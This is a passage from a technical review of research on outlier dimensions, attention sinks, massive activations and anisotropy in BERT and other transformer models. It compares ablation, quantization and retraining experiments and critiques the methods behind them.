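| Two random ones | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 308 | −2.2 | −23.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| 381 | −13.7 | −4.4 | −22.2 | −3.4 |
| 308 and 381 | −27.9 | −44.1 | −32.3 | −20.8 |
| 308 and 381, before fine-tuning | −1.4 | −1.6 | −2.9 | −1.7 |

The two outliers are evidently not interchangeable. Removing 308 does the most damage on STS-B, while removing 381 does the most on CoLA and MNLI. Their effects are also not additive. On SST-2, the separate losses sum to 4 points, but removing both lowers the score by 20.8, so the model may be able to compensate for the loss of one as long as it has the other.

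Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Average accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which confirms the original result. Results on other tasks were much noisier. Without dimensions 308 and 381, the STS-B score averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 15.3, so a single run gives a poor estimate of the drop there.

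In the last row of the table, Kovaleva and colleagues removed the two coordinates before fine-tuning, and MNLI performance fell by only 1.4 points. A fine-tuned BERT therefore depends on these coordinates, but it can learn the task nearly as well without them. The large drops in the other rows may largely reflect inputs unlike those in training, which is a general problem with zeroing activations. The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because even a randomly initialised BERT can learn GLUE tasks fairly well, and Kovaleva and colleagues expected it for that reason. If the zeroed parameters remain trainable, fine-tuning may also partly restore them.

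Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether dimensions 308 and 381 are special because their parameters are extreme or because the extremes recur at the same index. They removed the 24 largest biases in BERT-base, regardless of position, together with the corresponding gains. This raised the loss to 3.42, compared with 4.53 when they removed the two outliers. Removing the 24 largest gains and their corresponding biases raised it only to 2.74. They conclude that both magnitude and a consistent position matter.

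However, the "largest" parameters removed in this control probably include many that belong to the outliers. According to the paper's parameter values, dimension 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the twelve layers, and 308 has the largest gain in layers 8 to 11. The comparison still suggests that removing a coordinate from every layer does more damage than removing the same number of large parameters from scattered places, but it cannot separate the effect of magnitude from that of position.

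Luo and colleagues tried a gentler intervention on vectors the model had already computed. They averaged the vectors over each sentence, set the outliers to zero and trained a linear classifier on the result. For BERT, the best accuracy on SST-2 fell from 85.9% to 85.4%, and for RoBERTa it rose from 88.4% to 88.7%. These results are compatible with the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues found, because here the network had already used the outliers in its computation and the classifier could learn to rely on the other coordinates. The outliers can matter a great deal while BERT computes a sentence's vectors, yet add little to the final vectors that is useful for classifying sentiment.

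### Removing one coordinate from one late layer

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, come to a conclusion that seems to contradict *BERT Busters*. They study rogue dimensions, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in a given layer, and ask whether these also dominate the model's predictions. For each coordinate $i$ in layer $\ell$, they set the coordinate to zero in that layer alone and compute

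$$I(i,\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s)\,\Vert\,P(s\mid x_\ell^{\,i}=0)\big].$$

Here $P(s)$ is the intact model's probability distribution over its vocabulary for a prediction $s$, and the second distribution comes from the model without the coordinate. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For each coordinate in the last four layers, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions, then divided that average by the sum over all coordinates. They compared each coordinate's share of this total with its share of cosine similarity.

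Timkey and van Schijndel tested four models and found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, which they call rogue dimensions, did not dominate predictions in any of them. The mismatch was extreme in XLNet and GPT-2, where removing these coordinates barely changed predictions, and milder in the final layer of BERT. Still, removing a rogue dimension often alters predictions more than removing an ordinary coordinate does.

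Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies address different questions. A coordinate can be far more important than any other and still account for a small share of the total effect. If removing one coordinate changed predictions 100 times as much as removing any of the other 767, its share would be 100/867, or less than 12%. It would not dominate the model's behaviour, but it would stand out clearly against the random controls of Kovaleva and colleagues.

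The effect of removing a coordinate also depends on how many layers it is removed from. If it is set to zero only at the end of layer 9, layer 10 can restore part of it, because the LayerNorm parameters there can push it to an unusual value again. Removing the coordinate from all twelve layers prevents this from accumulating. Even that intervention is incomplete, because Kovaleva and colleagues left the LayerNorm after the attention sublayer intact, so the feed-forward network may still receive a large value at coordinate 308. Removal in the final layer can affect only the prediction. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing both outliers from layer 12 alone does not disrupt BERT-base, but the loss grew steadily as they included earlier layers. The layer 12 result agrees well with the small effects in Timkey and van Schijndel's experiment.

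Puccetti and colleagues removed each outlier dimension from one layer at a time and found that removing 381 does the most damage in layers 4 to 6. Timkey and van Schijndel could not have detected this because they tested only layers 9 to 12. That range does include layers 10 and 11, where removing 308 does the most damage. Timkey and van Schijndel also chose dimensions by their share of cosine similarity, which would not necessarily select 381. Kovaleva and colleagues report visibly high values for 308 in most layers but for 381 only in layers 7 to 10, yet removing 381 lowers MNLI accuracy far more than removing 308.

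The choice between accuracy and KL divergence explains less of the difference between the studies. If removing a coordinate changes a model's probabilities for two words from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the top word stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.31. Because KL divergence reflects changes that accuracy misses, it should make a coordinate look more influential, but the studies differ in the opposite direction. However, dividing by the total influence of all coordinates can hide a large effect, and so can using a pre-trained model if the damage occurs mainly in fine-tuned ones. This may be the case for coordinate 381. Removing it from BERT-base raises the masked-word loss only from 2.30 to 2.44, compared with 3.32 for removing 308, but removing 381 does more damage on MNLI.

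The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that rogue dimensions handle a small part of the model's linguistic abilities, such as punctuation and position, while Kovaleva and colleagues write that BERT relies heavily on its outliers. They can both be right if BERT uses these coordinates for a narrow function on which many later computations depend. To test this, one could remove each coordinate from all layers and measure the KL divergence, then repeat this one layer at a time, using the same BERT weights throughout.

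### Outliers that encode the answer

A coordinate can also become an outlier during fine-tuning by learning the task. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, four of them encoders, on five binary classification tasks, using four random seeds for each. They then tried to solve each task using only the highest-variance coordinate of the final sentence vector. Their classifier assigns one answer if the coordinate is above a threshold and the other if it is below. They searched over the training data to choose the threshold and which answer goes with each side.

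Averaged over the five tasks, the full BERT model scored 83.58 and the single coordinate scored 69.43. For RoBERTa, the scores were 88.17 and 71.21. For ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, they were 85.38 and 80.13, so one coordinate did nearly as well as the whole model. Rudman and colleagues infer that outlier dimensions store knowledge about the task in some models but not in others, and warn against generalising from BERT and RoBERTa.

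Some single coordinates in BERT nearly solve the tasks, but they are not the ones with the highest variance. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance performed only 0.56% worse than the full model. The best coordinate for each task averaged 82.21 in BERT and 87.66 in RoBERTa. Choosing the best of 768 coordinates and scoring it on the same data would inflate its score, but hardly by enough to explain a result so close to the full model's.

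These results are weaker evidence about dimensions 308 and 381 than the paper's title suggests. BERT had two high-variance coordinates before fine-tuning and 62 after, so most of the 62 cannot be the original outliers. The highest variance also rose, from 0.10 to 4.87. Such increases are expected when a model learns a task with two answers, because fine-tuning pushes the [CLS] vectors of the two classes apart, and this separation is enough to give a coordinate high variance. Rudman and colleagues find that high-variance coordinates usually classify well, but the variance may be a result of storing the answer in those coordinates rather than a sign that outliers are a natural place to store it.

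Their search may strengthen this correlation slightly because it is biased against low-variance coordinates. It tries thresholds in steps of 0.5 around each coordinate's mean, which gives several useful thresholds for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 2, but only the mean itself for one with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Rudman and colleagues found that outliers from pre-training remain outliers after fine-tuning, whatever the task or seed. The four most common outliers in fine-tuned BERT are also the four most common in DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. They note that they tested only fairly small models on tasks with two possible answers, so the same may not hold for question answering or text generation.

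### Position embeddings as the origin

Luo and colleagues trace the outliers to position embeddings. In their BERT-base, the embedding of the first position, which [CLS] occupies, has its lowest value at coordinate 557. No other position embedding has such an extreme, and neither do the token or segment embeddings. In RoBERTa the pattern is broader, and coordinate 588 has the highest value in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth position on.

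Luo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a token's position from its hidden vector. In the lowest three layers, it was almost always right. To measure how much each coordinate contributed to the prediction, they multiplied its value by its classifier weight and took the absolute value of the product. Coordinate 588 contributed the most in every layer of RoBERTa, and BERT's coordinate 557 contributed more than average.

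This is weaker evidence than it appears. A coordinate with a large value easily gets a large product, even if the value is the same at every position and so cannot distinguish them. Early positions are also more common than late ones, because few sentences are long, so a classifier does better if it favors them. The probe has no bias term, but it can build in this preference by putting weight on any nearly constant coordinate. An outlier would work well for this even if it contained no information about position.

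To test whether outliers depend on position embeddings, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from scratch twice, once with position embeddings and once without, for 200,000 steps on English Wikipedia. The model with position embeddings developed an outlier at coordinate 81, which held the highest value in 82.56% of the vectors, while the other model had no outliers. Luo and colleagues conclude that the outliers are directly related to position.

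Yet the model without position embeddings barely learned the language. Its perplexity was 354.0, as uncertain as choosing evenly among 354 words, compared with 4.3 for the other model. Luo and colleagues say that without position embeddings, RoBERTa treats a text as an unordered bag of words. The model may lack outliers because it has no position embeddings, or because outliers form only in models that learn to use context. A better experiment would supply word order in another way, such as through the relative distances between tokens, as some newer encoders do. If such a model predicted words well and still had no outliers, the case that position embeddings cause outliers would be much stronger.

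Kovaleva and colleagues found some evidence against a purely positional explanation. When they set selected weights to zero in the token, segment and position embeddings and in the LayerNorm that follows, the large values in later layers remained. The outliers in the trained model therefore do not need an extreme input to persist, although position embeddings might still have caused them to develop during training.

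### LayerNorm as mechanism or cause

The persistence of the outliers suggests that LayerNorm is involved. Luo and colleagues argue that it spreads the extreme value from the first position to the rest because all positions share the same gain. But LayerNorm processes each token separately, and the gain only scales values already in that token's vector, so it cannot copy a value from [CLS] to another token. More plausible explanations are a shared bias, which can shift every token's vector in the same way, and attention, which can carry information from [CLS] to other tokens.

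Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the outliers to extreme gains and biases at the same index throughout the model. To see when these develop, they trained a BERT-medium with 8 layers and 512 coordinates from scratch. Some gains and biases began to drift away from the rest after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. By the end of training, one coordinate, 417, was an outlier.

The timing suggests a link, but Puccetti and colleagues note that both changes also coincide with the end of learning-rate warmup. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the outliers help the model learn, result from learning or simply appear once the learning rate is high.

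Training sets the LayerNorm parameters, so they explain where the large values arise in a finished BERT but not why training favours them. A model can also have influential coordinates without BERT's arrangement of LayerNorm. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, a pre-LN model whose layers end in a feed-forward network, when they disabled weights of that network. Removing one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six increased perplexity more than 300-fold. The researchers say they do not know why the outliers emerge.

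### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions arise from the skewed distribution of words. A few tokens, such as "the", the period and [SEP], make up a large part of any training text, while most of the vocabulary is rare. To test this, they counted how often each token occurs in a reconstruction of BERT's training data and correlated these frequencies with the values of coordinates 308 and 381 in the hidden vectors. The correlation peaked at about 0.5 and was much larger than for random coordinates. It remained when they left out [CLS] and [SEP].

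The two outliers behave differently, though. Coordinate 381's correlation with frequency peaks in layers 4 to 6, where removing it also does the most damage. Coordinate 308's correlation is strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones, but removing it does the most damage in the late layers. RoBERTa's coordinate 588 resembles 381, and its coordinate 77 resembles 308. If an outlier were important because it encoded frequency, its correlation with frequency and the damage from removing it should rise and fall together across layers, but they do so for only one outlier in each model. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that position and frequency may both play a role. This would be reasonable, but the difference between the layers is not evidence that 308 encodes position.

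When Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers from BERT-base, the model predicted common words more often and rare words less often. This is consistent with a link between the outliers and word frequency, but common words would also be the best guess if, for any other reason, the model could no longer use the context.

The strongest evidence comes from three versions of BERT-medium, which Puccetti and colleagues trained from the same starting weights on different forms of the same text. In one, they placed a [SEP] after every sentence. In another, they placed a single [SEP] at the end of each 256-token sequence, which made [SEP] about ten times rarer. In the last, they kept a [SEP] after every sentence but swapped many occurrences of common words for random rare words. The table gives the accuracy on MNLI, with the index of the most damaging outlier in parentheses:

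| Training text | Full model | Without the outlier | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 (378) | 12.7 |
| [SEP] once per sequence | 79.2 | 47.4 (378) | 31.8 |
| Common words swapped for rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 (362) | 2.4 |

Flattening the distribution of words almost eliminated the damage from removing outlier dimensions, as the frequency account predicts. However, the swaps also filled the text with random words, destroying much of its meaning. The resulting model was worse even with no dimensions removed, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. A useful control would swap the same number of words for random ones of similar frequency, which would disrupt the text about as much but preserve its frequency distribution.

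The comparison between the other two versions fits the frequency account poorly. If the frequency of [SEP] drives the outliers, making it ten times rarer should have weakened them, but the damage more than doubled. Puccetti and colleagues note that this model developed only one damaging outlier, while the other version also had a weak one at dimension 281, so it may rely on its single outlier more heavily. If so, the amount of damage is a poor measure of how strongly frequency produces outliers, which also weakens the case built on the model with swapped words. The difference could also be due to chance, since each version was trained only once.

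Evidence from models of other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein sequence model or an audio model, and suggest that vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens are too small to produce them. They did find two in a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, and removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class test from 92.5% to 84.9%. This model works on image patches and has no vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation. The frequency account might still extend to images, since some patches, such as plain sky, are surely more common than others.

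Timkey and van Schijndel's observations fit both frequency and position. They found that rogue dimensions in all four of their models take distinctive values for the period, for the first token of the input or for both. The period is among the most frequent tokens. In BERT, the first token is always [CLS], which is both frequent and fixed in position, so its extreme values cannot decide between the two accounts. (The tokens with extreme values are also the ones that attract vertical attention, and Puccetti and colleagues connect the two patterns.)

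Rudman and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the field agrees that token frequency causes outlier dimensions. Token frequency is the best supported of the three explanations, because changing the training text changed the outliers while the model still learned to predict words reasonably well. The experiment that removed position embeddings lacks this advantage. But Puccetti and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other causes, and they leave open whether [SEP] matters because it is frequent or because of its special role.

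### Why the indices differ between models

BERT's architecture treats all 768 coordinates alike, so renumbering them and rearranging the weights to match would not change the model's predictions. Which coordinate becomes an outlier must therefore depend on the random starting weights and on training. Luo and colleagues saw this when their own RoBERTa developed an outlier at 81 instead of 588. Puccetti and colleagues saw both influences in BERT-medium models that shared starting weights. Two versions developed their main outlier at 378, while the version with swapped words developed outliers at 353 and 362.

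*The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides BERT-base models trained from different random seeds, with intermediate checkpoints for five of them, so outliers can be tracked during training. Puccetti and colleagues examined the model with seed 1 and found that its outliers were dimensions 218 and 674 at every checkpoint. Removing 218 began to hurt accuracy on MNLI after about 80,000 steps, and the damage grew until about a million steps, then fluctuated between checkpoints. Removing 674 alone did not have the expected effect over the same period, although the parameter criterion also selects it.

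This shows that dimensions 308 and 381 are not universal, but the evidence comes from one seed, which may not be typical. *The MultiBERTs* compares the models' gender bias in linking pronouns to occupations and finds that seed 1 differs significantly from seed 0. This difference has no known connection to outliers, but it is a reason to test the other seeds before generalising about how many outliers a BERT develops or when they start to matter.

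Researchers correcting for outliers therefore have to locate them again in every set of weights. In the model with seed 1, deleting dimensions 308 and 381 would most likely remove two ordinary coordinates and leave the real outliers in place. The model would keep its accuracy, so a researcher who took the indices from the literature could easily conclude that outliers don't matter.

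## How outlier dimensions and attention sinks depend on each other

In a trained BERT, the outlier dimensions seem to help produce the attention sinks. In the only published set of attention maps from this test, setting these dimensions to zero removed the vertical stripes that indicate sinks. There is also an effect in the other direction. Training BERT with an attention formula that lets a head output nothing made its largest activations about 34 times smaller. But the two phenomena are not a single mechanism, since decoders can have strong sinks without extreme activations, and extreme activations with few sinks.

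### What happens to the stripes without the outliers

Puccetti and colleagues removed outlier coordinates 308 and 381 from BERT-base and plotted the attention maps of all twelve heads in layer 10 for one MNLI example. The intact model's maps had conspicuous vertical bars, which disappeared when the outliers were removed. The diagonal patterns then looked stronger, but only because softmax weights must sum to one, so the weight lost from the bars moved to other positions.

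This is causal evidence, because changing the outliers changed the attention. But it comes from one input and one layer, and the intervention damages the model more broadly. Removing both coordinates throughout the network nearly doubles BERT's loss on masked words, so layer 10 receives vectors unlike those it received in training. Its heads might stop attending to [SEP] because they can no longer detect it, regardless of what the outliers normally do. Removing two random coordinates is a poor control for this, since it barely affects the model. A better control would be to remove enough ordinary coordinates to raise the loss by the same amount, and check whether the heads still attend to [SEP].

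Puccetti and colleagues also ran BERT on 1,500 sequences of Wikipedia text from Wikitext. For each token, they averaged the attention it received from all positions and correlated this with the magnitude of coordinate 308 or 381 in its hidden vector. Correlations were near zero for random coordinates and clearly higher on average for the outliers. The correlation for 308 was high from the second layer on and fell toward the final layers. For 381, it grew around layers 4 and 5 and vanished in the last layer. Some heads in the first and last layers had negative correlations. Without [CLS] and [SEP], the overall pattern was the same but less stable across heads.

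These correlations cover far more text than the layer 10 example, but they do not establish causation. Frequent tokens such as the period have both distinctive outlier values and high attention, so token identity could explain both. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that removing the outliers hurts BERT's performance because the model can no longer attend to special tokens, but they leave this for further work.

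### How one coordinate can attract attention

The attention formula does allow a single large coordinate to create a sink. Leaving out the bias of the key, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into one term for each coordinate $c$ of the hidden vector $x_j$:

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\sum_{c=1}^{768}\frac{x_{j,c}\,(q_i\cdot w_c)}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Here $w_c$ is the row of the head's key matrix that belongs to coordinate $c$. If $x_{j,c}$ is the same for every token, the coordinate adds the same amount to all scores from position $i$, and the softmax cancels it. An outlier can therefore draw attention to [SEP] only if its value there differs from its value elsewhere. Suppose its value is 10 at [SEP] and 2 at the other fourteen tokens of a short input, and $q_i\cdot w_c$ is 4. With $\sqrt{d_k}=8$, the score for [SEP] is 4 higher than the others, which gives [SEP] about 80%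 of the attention weight.

A stripe also requires $q_i\cdot w_c$ to be positive at nearly every position $i$. An outlier that is constant across tokens can help meet this condition because it adds the same component to every query. It could therefore contribute to a sink through the queries, although it does nothing through the keys.

In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) converted BERT to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.91% to 50.31%, although converting the weights alone barely reduced it. The main cause was the sum of the feed-forward network's output and its input, especially in layers 10 and 11. A few coordinates there were so large that 256 levels could not cover them and still distinguish the small ones. These outliers tended to occur at [SEP].

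Bondarenko and colleagues then plotted the products of query and key coordinates for one head in layer 11, on one sequence. Most tokens attended to [SEP], and a few of the head's 64 coordinates supplied most of the score. They infer that outliers in the hidden vectors cause these large products, and suggest that the outliers "merely help to facilitate" a useful attention pattern. The plot does not establish that the outliers are the cause, because each of the 64 coordinates is a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates of the hidden vector. Computing the 768 terms in the formula above would identify the ones responsible.

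### Why the softmax favours extreme values

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, propose a reason why BERT develops such values. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every feed-forward output in layers 10 and 11 that was more than 6 standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these outliers occurred at [SEP], periods and commas. All were in seven coordinates, mostly 180 and 720. The seven also include 308 and 381, but only partly overlap with the outliers that Puccetti and colleagues removed. One reason may be that Bondarenko and colleagues measured values before the LayerNorm, whose gain can shrink a large coordinate or enlarge a small one.

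Their explanation starts from the no-op hypothesis. For a head to add nothing, the weights on all tokens except the sinks would have to be zero, but a softmax weight is positive for any finite score. The head can only bring these weights closer to zero by widening the gap between the sink's score and the others. In a 128-token input with one sink and equal scores elsewhere, the gap must be 9.4 to leave 1% of the weight for the other 127 tokens, and each further tenfold reduction requires about another 2.3.

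The hidden vectors that enter the attention head have passed through LayerNorm, which compresses large values. The feed-forward network in the previous layer therefore has to produce an extremely large value for it to still be large enough after LayerNorm. Because the attention weights never reach zero, widening the gap between attention scores always reduces the training loss further, so Bondarenko and colleagues expect the outliers to keep growing as training continues.

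The last step is the least certain. The derivative of a softmax weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which shrinks as the weight approaches zero, so the pressure on the score fades. LayerNorm also limits the effect of a larger outlier. If 767 coordinates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, raising the remaining one from 30 to 300 increases its normalised value only from 20.3 to 27.6, and no increase can take it past $\sqrt{767}$, or 27.7. The other coordinates, however, shrink from about two thirds of their original size to an eleventh, so beyond a certain point a larger outlier mostly removes the differences between one [SEP] vector and another.

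### Training BERT with a different attention formula

If heads need extreme scores only because the softmax cannot output zero, a formula that can output zero should make the outliers unnecessary. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\eta)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\eta,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad \zeta\ge 1,\ \eta\le 0 .$$

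Here $s$ is the vector of scores from one position. ($\eta$ replaces the original's $\gamma$, which already denotes the LayerNorm gain.) With $\zeta=1$ and $\eta=-0.025$, every weight below 0.0244 becomes exactly zero. An even share in a 128-token input is about a third of that, so a head can output nothing by spreading its attention evenly. Clipped weights also pass no gradient back, which removes the pressure to widen the gap.

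The second formula, gated attention, keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies the head's output at each position by a number between 0 and 1:

$$o_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(G(x_i)\big)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Each head has its own small network $G$, which computes the gate from that head's 64-coordinate slice of the hidden vector. A gate near zero makes the head's output at position $i$ close to zero, regardless of which tokens the head attends to.

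Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch on masked words with each formula, using two random seeds. The table shows the perplexity on masked words, the largest activation in the output of the attention layers, and the kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The last column shows the perplexity after the model is converted to 8-bit integers.

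| Attention formula | Perplexity | Largest activation | Kurtosis | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| Gated attention | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |

As a control, the clipped softmax experiment stretched only the upper end, so that weights could reach exactly one but not zero, and this left the largest activation at 741. Lowering $\eta$ in small steps reduced it steadily, from 407 at −0.005 to 39 at −0.015. The hypothesis predicts both results, and they are the best evidence that the attention formula causes much of the outliers' size in BERT. Gated attention was less consistent, with the largest activation ranging from 39 to 177 across seven versions.

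Performance on masked words improved slightly, but probably not because the outliers were smaller, since the lowest perplexity, 4.35, came from a clipped model whose largest activation was still 198. The activation measurements also don't establish whether the retrained models have outlier dimensions as Kovaleva and colleagues define them, with extreme LayerNorm parameters at the same index in many layers.

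The effect on the sinks is less clear. Bondarenko and colleagues conclude from example attention maps that heads in both retrained models can still perform partial no-ops, without strong outliers elsewhere in the network, but they do not report how much attention [SEP] receives on average. That average could well have fallen, because clipped softmax removes the need for a sink as well as the need for extreme scores. Measuring it would be the simplest way to find out how tightly sinks and outlier dimensions are linked in BERT.

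Changes outside attention can shrink outliers too. In the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a family of decoders, applying weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) to the LayerNorm gains reduced the largest activation from 340 to 88 with the ordinary softmax. With the same penalty, clipped softmax left it between 62 and 106 but made the kurtosis much worse, which Bondarenko and colleagues cannot explain. In a Vision Transformer, adding one LayerNorm after the input embeddings reduced the largest activation from 359 to 81. The need for a no-op may produce large values, but normalisation strongly affects their size.

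### Sinks without extreme activations in decoders

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, separated attention sinks from massive activations, which are extreme values that a few tokens have in a few coordinates. They trained decoders with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied one design choice at a time. (The conference version is titled *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*.)

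In an ordinary pre-LN decoder, one or two early layers add these spikes to the running sum, where they remain until late layers cancel them. Before each attention sublayer, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which is determined almost entirely by the spikes, so all other coordinates shrink to nearly zero. Different spike tokens therefore end up with almost the same vector and key, and a head can easily learn to direct its queries toward that key. The table shows what happened when Sun and colleagues changed this design. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

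| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but input RMSNorm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| RMSNorm replaced by a coordinate-wise function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per head, computed from the hidden vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate per head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
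| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalisation shrank the massive activations but left the sinks in place, so a decoder doesn't need extreme values to form a sink. Training only on predictions with a long preceding context made the activations ten times larger but removed most of the sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of pre-LN and that neither requires the other.

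Experiments with gates support the no-op hypothesis. A gate that depends on the text removes most sinks, while a fixed gate, which cannot switch a head off for one token and on for the next, removes few. The position of the gate may also matter. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a gate reduced the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 but hardly changed the attention on sinks. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate on the value vectors reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token kept 29.7% of the attention. A gate on the values can shorten a sink's value vector, but it cannot switch off a head at the position that is attending, so the head may still need a sink for its attention.

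### What carries over to BERT

BERT is a post-LN model, yet its outliers and sinks still fall on the same tokens. Pre-LN may cause this overlap in modern decoders, but it can't be the only arrangement that does. Sun and colleagues varied pre-LN decoders and did not test a post-LN encoder.

Two parts of their mechanism do not fit BERT. In a decoder, the causal mask makes each attention sublayer apply the same transformation to the first token in every text, which reliably turns it into a spike token. This does not happen to [CLS]. BERT also has no running sum that could carry a spike unchanged through the middle layers, so an outlier that recurs at the same index across layers depends more on the LayerNorm gains and biases, or on each layer producing it again.

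The explanation for periods and line breaks may transfer better to BERT. Sun and colleagues find that these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers of a decoder, which isolates them from the text much as the causal mask isolates the first token. BERT's [SEP] tokens also attend mainly to themselves and each other, so they could become nearly constant vectors in a similar way. Attention weights must also sum to one in both kinds of model.

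The decoder results suggest that correcting for one phenomenon may not correct for the other. A BERT with small activations may still have misleading stripes in its attention maps. Removing outlier dimensions from an already trained BERT is a different case, because its heads learned to use those dimensions to help find [SEP] and cannot learn another way without further training.

### Newer encoders

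A search of the preprint literature found no measurements of attention sinks or outlier dimensions in ModernBERT, NeoBERT or similar encoders. These encoders differ from BERT in several relevant design choices, so the older results are a poor substitute for measuring them directly.

Le Breton and colleagues write that all newer encoders use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position instead of adding a position vector to the input. Luo and colleagues traced BERT's outliers to those added vectors, so rotary embeddings remove that source. Like Llama-style decoders, NeoBERT and its Hebrew counterpart *NeoDictaBERT* (2025) also combine RMSNorm before each sublayer with SwiGLU, a feed-forward design that multiplies two transformed copies of its input. Sun and colleagues found that SwiGLU amplifies spikes efficiently, although an ordinary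 feed-forward network produced spikes nearly as large. NeoBERT might therefore have massive activations more like a decoder's than BERT's, but it has no causal mask, so it is unclear which tokens would carry them.

Position encoding may also affect where sinks form. According to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), decoders with standard rotary embeddings often have a strong sink at the first token, while a variant that rotates more slowly can produce additional sinks elsewhere. In ModernBERT's local layers, the sliding window prevents a token in the middle of a long document from attending to [CLS] or to a [SEP] at the end, so a no-op head would have to attend to a nearby token instead, perhaps a comma. Comparing the local and global layers on the same document would test this.

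Researchers could also isolate the effect of the causal mask with existing models. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes ModernBERT models whose further training switches to predicting the next word and then back to predicting masked words, alongside models that train only on masked words. Both groups have the same architecture, so a stronger sink at the first token in the group trained on next-word prediction would point to the training objective and its mask.

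## Anisotropy and the few dimensions behind it

BERT gives fairly similar vectors even to unrelated tokens. In layer 11 of BERT-base, the cosine similarity between random tokens from different texts averages 0.506, whereas vectors with random directions would average 0. Researchers call this uneven use of directions anisotropy. One of the 768 coordinates contributes about 88% of the layer 11 average, and some researchers conclude that anisotropy is merely an artifact of cosine similarity. Others find it in almost every transformer and consider it inherent to attention, a disagreement that arises partly because the two groups measure different things.

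### Anisotropy as an average cosine

The most common measure comes from Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, a comparison of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. For each layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosine similarity between them. With $n$ random pairs of hidden vectors $u_s$ and $v_s$, the measure is

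$$\hat A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\cos(u_s,v_s).$$

The average was above zero in every layer of BERT and generally rose with depth, but it was much higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. In GPT-2's last layer it was almost 1. Ethayarajh interprets these values as a sign that the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone.

The measure was meant as a baseline for similarity scores. Suppose the vectors of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, and those of random words average 0.99. Two occurrences of the word are then less alike, on average, than two unrelated words, although 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the layer's $\hat A$ from each similarity score.

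Chance alone cannot explain BERT's high average cosine similarity. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so an average over many pairs should be very close to zero. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, compared several transformers with normally distributed vectors of equal variance in every direction and found that such vectors would very rarely produce cosines as high as the models' averages.

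A short calculation shows what the average cosine depends on. If $u$ and $v$ are independent draws from the same layer, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u,v)]=\lVert m\rVert^2,\qquad m=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right].$$

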